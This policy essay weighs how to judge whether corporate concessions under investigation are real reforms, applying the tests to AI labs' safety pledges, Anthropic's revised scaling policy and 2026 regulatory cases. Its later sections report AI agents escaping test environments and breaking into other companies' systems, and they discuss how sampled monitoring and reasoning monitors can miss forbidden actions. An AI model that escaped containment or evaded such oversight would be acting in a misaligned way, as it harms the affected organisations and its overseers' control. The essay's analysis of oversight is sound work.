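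To judge outside access, the chair can list what she would have demanded under subpoena and check how much of it the outsiders may read and publish. This test is weak because an honest company may also refuse access. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) points out that activists may target the one company that publishes its figures, because those are the only figures they can examine. Larkfield, for example, might fear becoming the only nursing-home company whose residents' falls anyone can count.

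It matters how much a measure costs and how hard it is to reverse, because a company can easily drop a cheap measure once the hearings are over. An engineer can switch off an app feature in an afternoon, whereas a company that has sold a dangerous factory would struggle to buy it back. But observers tend to overestimate the cost because companies include money they would have spent anyway, as the banks did with the levy to fund ASIC. A measure that is hard to reverse is also hard to correct if it turns out to be a mistake.

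An outside enforcer matters because members of a voluntary programme can enjoy its reputation without doing the work. Lenox, who helped test Responsible Care against the pollution data, distinguishes "laggards", which join a programme but don't improve, from "loners", which improve without joining. A membership list therefore doesn't show an observer which companies have improved.

A trade association cannot easily punish its own members, because heavy penalties may break antitrust law and a member can leave to escape them. Lenox's co-author Andrew King argues that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of government action to discipline members (Tuck School of Business). But even an independent enforcer can check the wrong thing, as the chemical industry's auditors did when they examined management systems instead of pollution.

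If a company intends to keep its promise, a law that requires the same thing adds little burden and forces its competitors to follow. Opposition to such a law is therefore suspicious, unless the law is badly drafted. Support is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company risks little by endorsing a bill that has no chance of passing, and a large company may welcome a rule because smaller ones can't afford to comply. The company's lobbying records are a better guide than its press releases, if the chair can get them.

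An observer can judge a concession by whether it lasts, but that means waiting, and by then the inquiry may be years late. A measure can also last without being a real reform. The cigarette companies' research body lasted for decades because it was useful to them. Even a good measure may last only because the pressure never really ended. If surveillance helps keep companies to their promises, as Short and Toffel found, a regulator who stops looking because a promise has been kept may remove the reason it was kept.

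### Putting the evidence together

No single test can distinguish reform from preemption, so the chair has to combine strong clues with weak ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how to do this. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that of 1,000 concessions like Larkfield's, 300 are reforms and 700 are mere preemption. Before looking at the details, the chair should put the chance that Larkfield's is a reform at 30%. Suppose also that 60% of reforms and 80% of preemptive concessions come out just before a hearing, and that half of reforms but only 10% of preemptive concessions give outsiders access and let them publish what they find.

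| Concessions that fit the evidence so far | Reforms | Mere preemption | Chance of reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Announced just before a hearing | 180 | 560 | 24% |
| Also give outsiders access they can publish from | 90 | 56 | 62% |

The suspicious timing lowers the chance that the concession is a reform by only six points, because most reforms have similar timing. Larkfield's offer of access raises the chance by 38 points, because few insincere companies would offer it. If Larkfield refused access instead, 90 reforms and 504 other concessions would fit the evidence, and the chance would fall to 15%.

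The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If 30% of insincere companies offered access, perhaps because they had learned to give outsiders a harmless selection of files, the final figure would be 35% instead of 62%. The chair might also start at 10% for a company with a bad record, the kind for which Toffel and Short found no evidence of improvement. The same two pieces of evidence would then raise her estimate only to 29%.

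She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the outside inspectors who see Larkfield's logs also enforce its staffing promise, access and enforcement are largely the same evidence. The calculation also assumes that a company's timing gives her no further information about whether it will offer access.

Social scientists have debated whether to use this method on single historical cases. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, set out guidelines for doing so. They caution that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously, but they think the method can help find exactly where two people disagree. For example, one senator may distrust Larkfield because of its record, and another because she thinks a guilty company would happily open its logs. More information about the record could change only the first senator's mind.

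### How the past cases score

The table shows how one concession from each industry scores on the tests: the Australian banks' 2016 plan, the cigarette companies' 1954 research promise, Responsible Care in the United States in the 1990s, Instagram's safety tools for teenagers before the 2026 settlement, and INPO. The scores are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Test | Banks | Tobacco | Chemicals | Instagram | Nuclear | When could an observer tell? |
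|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began before the threat | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear | No | Roughly at the time; internal files may settle it later |
| Addressed the complaint | Partly | In words only | Partly | Partly | Yes | At the time, for harms already known |
| Outsiders could see what an inquiry would compel | No | No | No | No | Partly | At the time |
| Costly and hard to reverse | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Mostly at the time |
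| Independent enforcer | No | No | No | No | Yes, the NRC | At the time |
| Supported a binding version | Partly | No | No | Unclear | NRC rules already applied | At the time, though private lobbying may emerge later |
| Survived | Partly | In name | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only in hindsight |

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began after the accident at Three Mile Island, so it fails the test that critics most often apply. Its strengths are access, cost and enforcement. An observer could not have seen all of these on the day INPO opened, but could have seen most of them long before anyone could measure its effect on safety.

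The tobacco case is more striking because an observer in 1954 could have found good reasons for doubt without seeing any secret memos. The companies paid for the research committee, outsiders couldn't demand results from the companies' own laboratories, and no one could penalise the companies for breaking their promise. These facts wouldn't have proved deception, but they would have given legislators enough reason not to wait for the committee's results.

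A voluntary program can last without succeeding. Responsible Care, for example, is still running, although its early members did no better on pollution than other companies.

These scores can't validate the tests, because the same five cases helped to suggest the tests and only one of them is a clear success. A fair trial would score a batch of new concessions on the day companies announced them, then compare the original scores with the results several years later.

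### Does suspicion remove the reason to concede?

If outsiders treat every concession as a trick, a company gains nothing by conceding and may as well fight. This objection is serious because a threatened company can sometimes do more good than a legislature, and do it years sooner.

Suppose Larkfield can make a shallow concession that costs it $1 million or a deep one that costs $4 million, and public credit is worth $5 million to it. If the public gives credit for neither, Larkfield does nothing. If the public gives credit for both, Larkfield makes the shallow one, because it gains $4 million that way and only $1 million from the deep one. Larkfield has a reason to make the deep concession only if the public gives credit for that one alone. A public that dismisses all concessions, or trusts them all, therefore discourages deep reform.

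Larkfield can also get credit for its concessions without the inquiry being cancelled. The chair can praise the extra nurses and still ask for the incident logs. If Larkfield hands over its rosters voluntarily, she can drop her questions about them and hold two days of hearings instead of ten. A court or regulator can reduce the penalty for a company that came forward early. Larkfield then gains by conceding, and the families still learn what happened.

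The objection still partly holds because observers make mistakes. If the chair recognises a deep concession only 70% of the time, Larkfield can expect $3.5 million in credit for a concession that costs $4 million, so it won't make one. She could fix this by offering more credit or by recognising deep concessions more reliably, for example by hiring someone who knows how to read a nursing home's staffing records.

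## What did AI labs promise between 2023 and mid-2026, and did they keep it?

AI companies' promises are harder to check than a nursing home's staffing records, because many of the promises are vague and the companies hold most of the evidence. But the promises are public, and researchers have tried to score them.

| Date | Promise | Who made it | Political setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Eight commitments on testing, security and openness | Seven companies, rising to 16 by July 2024 | The Biden White House wanted legislation to follow |
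| From September 2023 | Safety frameworks | Anthropic, then 11 others by early 2026 | The companies' own initiative, which lawmakers later drew on |
| November 2023 | Access for British government testers before release | Four developers | AI summit at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | To publish safety frameworks and hold back models too risky to release | 16 companies, with more joining later | AI summit in Seoul |
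| August 2024 | Testing by a US government centre | OpenAI and Anthropic | Last months of the Biden administration |
| May 2026 | Testing by the same centre | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | The Trump administration had renegotiated the earlier agreements |

### What the companies agreed to

In the 2023 commitments, the companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, with help from outside experts, and to work towards sharing what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Finally, they agreed to reward people who found flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on new models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer.

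The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* described these commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but nobody settled who would decide when regulations had met that condition.

The promises covered less than the announcement suggested. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which at the time meant systems such as GPT-4. If the frontier moves as models improve, that wording doesn't cover a new model that is only the second best in the world. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* gave them a different test, which covered a model if it was more powerful than the company's own best existing model. This test could cover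 the world's second-best model, but it could still exclude a company's cheaper models.

The Seoul promises went further on paper. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates them to 21 May 2024. The first 16 signatories included Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. They promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure a model's dangers and respond to them. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't mitigate its risks.

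Anthropic had published the first such framework eight months earlier. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed, and note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This counts in favour of the voluntary promises, because some of them, like the Australian banks' code of practice, became something a public authority could enforce.

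### Letting governments test the models

By late April 2024, nearly six months after the Bletchley summit, three of the four developers had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The American one has produced more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

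By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is valuable because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and testers learn little about that ability from the refusal alone.

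This is probably the best access any government had obtained from the labs by consent. But the agreements cover what models can do, especially where it affects national security. They don't let CAISI find out what a company's managers knew about an incident, and any improvements companies make as a result are voluntary. NIST announced the number of evaluations but not their results, so the public had to trust that the testing was good.

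### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most careful check of the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

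The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%.

Companies scored highest on the commitment to label AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%. Half of them didn't make models that produce images or sound, and the researchers gave those companies full marks, which raised the average. A company could get four of the 30 points this way, as many as Apple earned in total. Without the four labelling items, the overall average for all 16 companies would fall to about 47%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84% on labelling, which was higher than the score for any other commitment.

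Protecting model weights scored worst, at 17%, and 11 companies got nothing. Rewards for people who report flaws came next, at 34%. The individual items show more clearly what companies did and didn't do:

| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
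| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It tests for every type of risk the commitments list | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would also do for marketing. All 16 belonged to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their 2024 testing agreements.

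The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Early joiners also did better than late ones among the American electric utilities that promised to cut emissions. Two extra months can't explain much of the gap between the AI signatories. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the commitments, and if so, the promises may have changed little.

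The study can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because the researchers scored only companies that had signed. A score of 80% could mean that the promise worked or that the company would have done the same things anyway.

### What a score can miss

A company may keep a promise without publicizing it, so the 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights didn't necessarily leave them unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Some of the 11 also largely don't develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

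The opposite mistake is more worrying. A scorer who relies on company documents will give credit for a programme that exists mainly on paper. Such a scorer would have credited the cigarette companies with an independent research committee in the 1950s and, more recently, given Instagram a point for "Take a Break" reminders that testers later couldn't find.

Vague promises make both mistakes more likely. The companies promised to advance privacy and protect children, without defining either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the promise. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

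Adding up points also treats unequal commitments as equal. Supporting AI training for students and workers counts for as much as a programme to catch employees who steal model weights, so a company that wanted a high score with the least effort would start with the training.

### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is intended as a broader measure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

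Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The previous edition, from winter 2025, gave OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D.

The reviewers graded companies against the reviewers' own standards for safe development, which are stricter than anything the companies had agreed to, so a low grade doesn't show that a company broke its promises. Some headings also reflect the institute's views. Even a company that had kept every promise could lose marks for not endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, or for not answering the institute's survey.

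But the index does contain evidence about particular promises. Mistral and Z.ai had signed up in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Two years later, neither had published one. This is about as clear a failure as the record contains, because anyone can see whether a framework exists. (The reviewers nevertheless gave companies without frameworks a little credit for having signed safety commitments.)

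Other findings show that a company can keep a promise and still leave much of the danger in place. The White House commitment on testing covered major public releases. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. That is compatible with the commitment, but an AI system can cause harm before its public release, for example if someone steals it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so it would be unfair to conclude that the others were more careful.

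The reviewers found almost no truly independent review of the companies' own safety tests, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers. Payment gives even an honest tester a reason to want more work from the company.

The institute says it assumes that official reports are truthful because it can't check them, and that it doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights because they disclose so little. Five of the nine companies returned its survey. A committee with subpoena power could ask for the security records of all nine.

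### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this retreat began before governments had a durable alternative. The White House commitments were supposed to last until governments had one.

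Anthropic's case is the best documented, because the company explained itself at length. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required it to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

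Anthropic kept part of this promise when it came due. In May 2025 it switched on its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It says the cost was reasonable. The higher levels would have been much more demanding, and the company replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
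|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Implied pause | No promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards set in advance | For two levels beyond current models | For the next level only |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such duty |
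| Radiological and nuclear risks | Covered | Removed |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected clear warning signs, but its models often fell into a "zone of ambiguity". They passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company hoped. And some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the strongest level of security for model weights wasn't currently achievable and would probably require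 help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped and others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead. Suppose five labs are each about to release a model that could help terrorists make a weapon, and the terrorists need only one. If one lab holds back, the danger stays the same, and it disappears only if all five do. Each lab can therefore truthfully say that its own release adds no danger, and all five go ahead.

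The argument is sound as far as it goes, but every lab can use it equally well, so it supports regulation much better than it supports going ahead. It also fails for a lab that is well ahead of the others, because its release would give the terrorists something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic partly accepts this in its new policy, where it says it will adopt stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead or if its competitors adopt them.

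Anthropic's promise to pause was never unconditional. The first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it never went ahead when its own rules required a pause. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the change amounts to breaking the promise.

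Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

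They are probably right that an honest weak promise is better than a strong false one, but the episode makes the next promise harder to trust. In Glachant's model of voluntary agreements, a firm keeps its word only as long as keeping it costs no more than breaking it. Anthropic rewrote the safeguards that had become too expensive and kept the rest, as the model predicts, even if everyone at the company was sincere in 2023. An outsider who wants to know how a lab will behave when safety becomes very expensive can't learn much from a policy that the lab is free to revise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in force by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.

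The retreat also seems inconsistent with the promise that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made in Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't mitigate. The report of that promise mentions no exception for competitors' actions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other leading companies, including those in China, stopping too.

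### Chatbots and children

The promises so far mostly concerned future rules. In three other cases, an official body was examining, or was about to examine, what a company's product had done.

| Company | Official action | Concession | What happened to the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 September 2025: FTC orders | Parental controls, announced 2 September and launched 29 September | It opened nine days after the announcement |
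| Character.AI | The same FTC orders | October 2025: limits on minors | The orders had already gone out |
| X | 5 January 2026: first contact from Ofcom; 12 January: formal investigation | By 15 January: restrictions on images made with Grok | Still open in October 2026, but narrower |

In the summer of 2025, parents were suing chatbot makers over their children's suicides, as Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reported. On 2 September, OpenAI said parents would soon be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' and control some features. eWeek's *OpenAI Will Add Parental Controls to ChatGPT This Month* noted that the company previewed its plans for the next 120 days instead of waiting until each feature was ready.

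The lawsuits are the most likely reason for the hurry. But an inquiry also seemed possible, since Holyoak, one of the FTC's three commissioners, had been encouraging the agency to study companion chatbots. On 11 September, after a 3 to 0 vote, the FTC ordered OpenAI, Character.AI's parent company and five others to hand over information, so OpenAI did not avoid an inquiry, if that was one of its aims.

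OpenAI released the controls on 29 September, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), and they are still in place. In July 2026 it extended the safety alerts to also notify parents if it bans their teenager's account for violent activity. Only parents who have linked their accounts receive the alerts.

The new settings give parents none of the information the FTC had asked for, such as how OpenAI tested its chatbot for harm. In one of the lawsuits, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. New features can't settle that claim because it concerns the company's past decisions.

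Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, conceded more. In October 2025 it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which were much of what the product offered them. OpenAI kept its teenage users and gave their parents some settings. But the FTC had already sent its orders, and Character.AI still had to answer them. The agency had asked, among other things, how companies develop and approve their characters, which mattered for the children who had already used them.

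### Grok and the British regulator

The third case moved much faster. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to create undressed images of real people, including children, and share them on the social network X. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, but Ofcom still opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

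By the 15th, X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but said its investigation would continue, to "get answers into what went wrong". Larkfield's committee chair could have responded to the extra nurses in the same way. Ofcom was in a strong position to continue because it had a statute, compulsory powers, and the ability to fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

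However, Ofcom's powers over AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act were limited, as it explained in February (Ofcom, 2026). Its open case is against X, where people shared the images, not against xAI, which built the chatbot.

During the investigation, Ofcom then used its formal powers to find a problem that the public hadn't been complaining about. Under certain conditions, accounts whose users had not proved they were adults could still see pornography that X was supposed to block. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it.

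On 14 October 2026, Ofcom announced that because of this fix, it would stop investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content and would concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the reasonable justification that narrowing the case would help Ofcom finish the rest promptly. Children in Britain also got better protection sooner than they would have from a fine in 2027.

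X's first concession, in January, did not change Ofcom's inquiry, but its later one ended part of it. Ofcom has made no finding on whether X properly assessed the risks to children, and says it may return to the question only if further information emerges.

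## What did AI labs concede when Congress began to investigate in 2026?

Ofcom opened its case against X a week after first contacting the company. Members of Congress moved more slowly when AI systems began breaking into other companies' computers in 2026, and most had no power to compel anything. That gave the labs several months to offer reforms.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents involving its own agents the same month. The table lists, in order, the main events that followed, but some of the offers had causes other than the pressure listed beside them.

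| Date in 2026 | Pressure on the labs | What the labs offered |
|---|---|---|
| July | News of the break-ins | The head of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body |
| August | 10th: House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic | 26th: OpenAI publishes its own account |
| Early and mid-September | 10th: Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | 12th: Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development |
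| 29 September | Senator Mark Warner asks the Senate to pass an AI safety bill | Six companies sign an accord at the White House |
| October | The FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | 15th: Anthropic announces evaluators with access like an employee's |
| November | Congress returns after the midterm elections | OpenAI announces four outside assessors |

### The letters and the investigation

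The White House was talking to the labs before Congress wrote to them. On 4 August it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models (Nolan, 2026). The public couldn't read those rules, as the headline of Nolan's Fortune report on the meeting, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, suggests.

Six days later, House Democrats sent two letters, one to OpenAI with 29 signatures and one to Anthropic with 22 (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The members asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents during tests and whether any had evaded its safety controls. They asked Anthropic what it had changed since its own incidents. They also called for hearings, which they couldn't convene because they were in the minority.

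OpenAI published its account of the incident on 26 August, two days after the House Democrats' deadline for answers.

Hawley was a more serious threat because his party, the Republicans, ran the Senate. He chairs the disaster management subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. On 10 September he sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He also asked for a wide range of documents about the incident and the company's internal policies, Curi reported. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI hadn't taken more drastic action once its researchers knew agents were misbehaving.

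Hawley also had help from people inside the industry. His letter cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that he used such warnings to bolster the inquiry. Two days before the letter, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation and accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety.

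It's less clear that Hawley could have forced OpenAI to answer. His subcommittee isn't one of the two Senate panels whose chairs can issue a subpoena alone, so he would probably have needed a Democrat's agreement or the full committee's help.

Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess the company's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

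### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI's public reply to both senators was a statement to the press. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said the company had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report on what happened".

This can't have satisfied Hawley, because that report had prompted his investigation. He had complained that OpenAI "redacted many important details" in it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had also reviewed the incident, but their review was incomplete and limited in scope.

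Still, OpenAI deserves some credit for the report. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, points out that the evidence for Hawley's charge of recklessness came from OpenAI's own account. This voluntary disclosure helped to start the inquiry. A company that only wanted to keep investigators away would have published a less revealing account.

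The report didn't establish what OpenAI's managers had known. On 29 September the New York Times, drawing on company emails, reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-in. Hawley's request for internal documents could have produced such evidence, but reporters obtained some of it first.

There seems to be no public record of OpenAI answering Hawley's 16 questions, or of a hearing or subpoena on the incident by early December. The company may have replied privately. The congressional schedule also worked against Hawley. On the day of his deadline, Warner said he expected Congress to be away until after the elections of 3 November.

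While the senators were gone, the FTC demanded documents from both labs over recent safety incidents. OpenAI also faced a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and a court could eventually order it to hand over records to the plaintiffs, as courts did with the cigarette companies.

### Offers to slow down

By the time Hawley wrote, OpenAI had already made its biggest concession by pausing reinforcement learning on its frontier models until it finished work on security. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries many approaches and the developer's software rewards the successful ones. Much of the recent progress in AI agents has depended on it, so a pause gives competitors a chance to catch up.

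OpenAI also promised to monitor its models' written reasoning during advanced training and use, because an agent planning to do something forbidden may write out the plan there first.

Both measures dealt with the actual problem. But OpenAI alone would decide when the security work was finished, and outsiders could not check whether the pause was still in force. The pause also covered training, not products. At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI launched a range of tools meant to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

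On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for the whole industry to slow down. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, summarises his three steps:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
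3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could take the first step alone, and did so a month later. It needed cooperation from its competitors for the second and from governments for the third. Amodei's call therefore committed Anthropic to much less than it might seem, although he couldn't have promised the other two steps on their behalf.

Some legislators wanted to make a slowdown compulsory. In the week of Hawley's letter, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Representative Greg Casar, who had led the House letter to OpenAI with Doris Matsui, was to sponsor it in the House.

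### A standards body run by the industry

In mid-September, CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The talks had begun before Hawley acted and before the resignation, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), who cites CNN in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. They grew out of an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July.

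Hassabis wanted a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and fines them. FINRA can do this because US law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker expelled from FINRA can't simply stay in business, whereas an AI lab could leave a purely voluntary body whenever it disliked a result.

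Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that labs test one another's models before release, including those of three or four leading Chinese companies. Rivals would know what to look for and have good reason to find faults. But they might go easy on each other, since their own models would soon be tested too, and labs would be reluctant to show unreleased models to competitors.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools. She wanted shared ways of measuring danger, a way to report failed checks outside the company, and a requirement that companies fix what testers find. Otherwise, she warned, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise".

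On 15 September, Politico reported that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would legally require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators in their development work. If it became law, a lab could no longer drop its evaluators when they became inconvenient.

### The accord of 29 September

The signatories were President Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let the government's AI centre test its models.

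Reports use two names for the document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Basu call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The news agency ANI, which quoted most of the text, gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That is probably the formal title, and the other looks like the White House's name for the deal. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

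The terms fit on one page, with the signatures on another. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) carries nearly all of them. Each company promises four layers of checks:

| Layer | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them getting into other systems | How much monitoring is enough |
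| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | The team's size and powers |
| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Which auditor, and on what terms |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | Whether anyone else sees the reports |

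The first layer covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The promise that models won't get into systems "in unintended ways" is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino. The accord covers only the companies' future conduct, so it gave Hawley nothing he had asked for.

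The company chooses its own auditor. In the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The quoted clauses do not define independence or rule out an auditor who depends on the company for income.

The auditor also has a narrow task, which is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a lab sets up software to review a random 5% of its agents' actions, and an agent takes ten forbidden actions. The chance that the software reviews none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and an auditor could still truthfully report that it was working as intended. The chemical industry's auditors had the same difficulty when they checked management systems.

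None of the reported clauses requires a company to publish anything, including the auditors' findings, which go to the board committee. The White House commitments of 2023 were vaguer about how companies should supervise themselves, but they included a promise to publish reports on new models.

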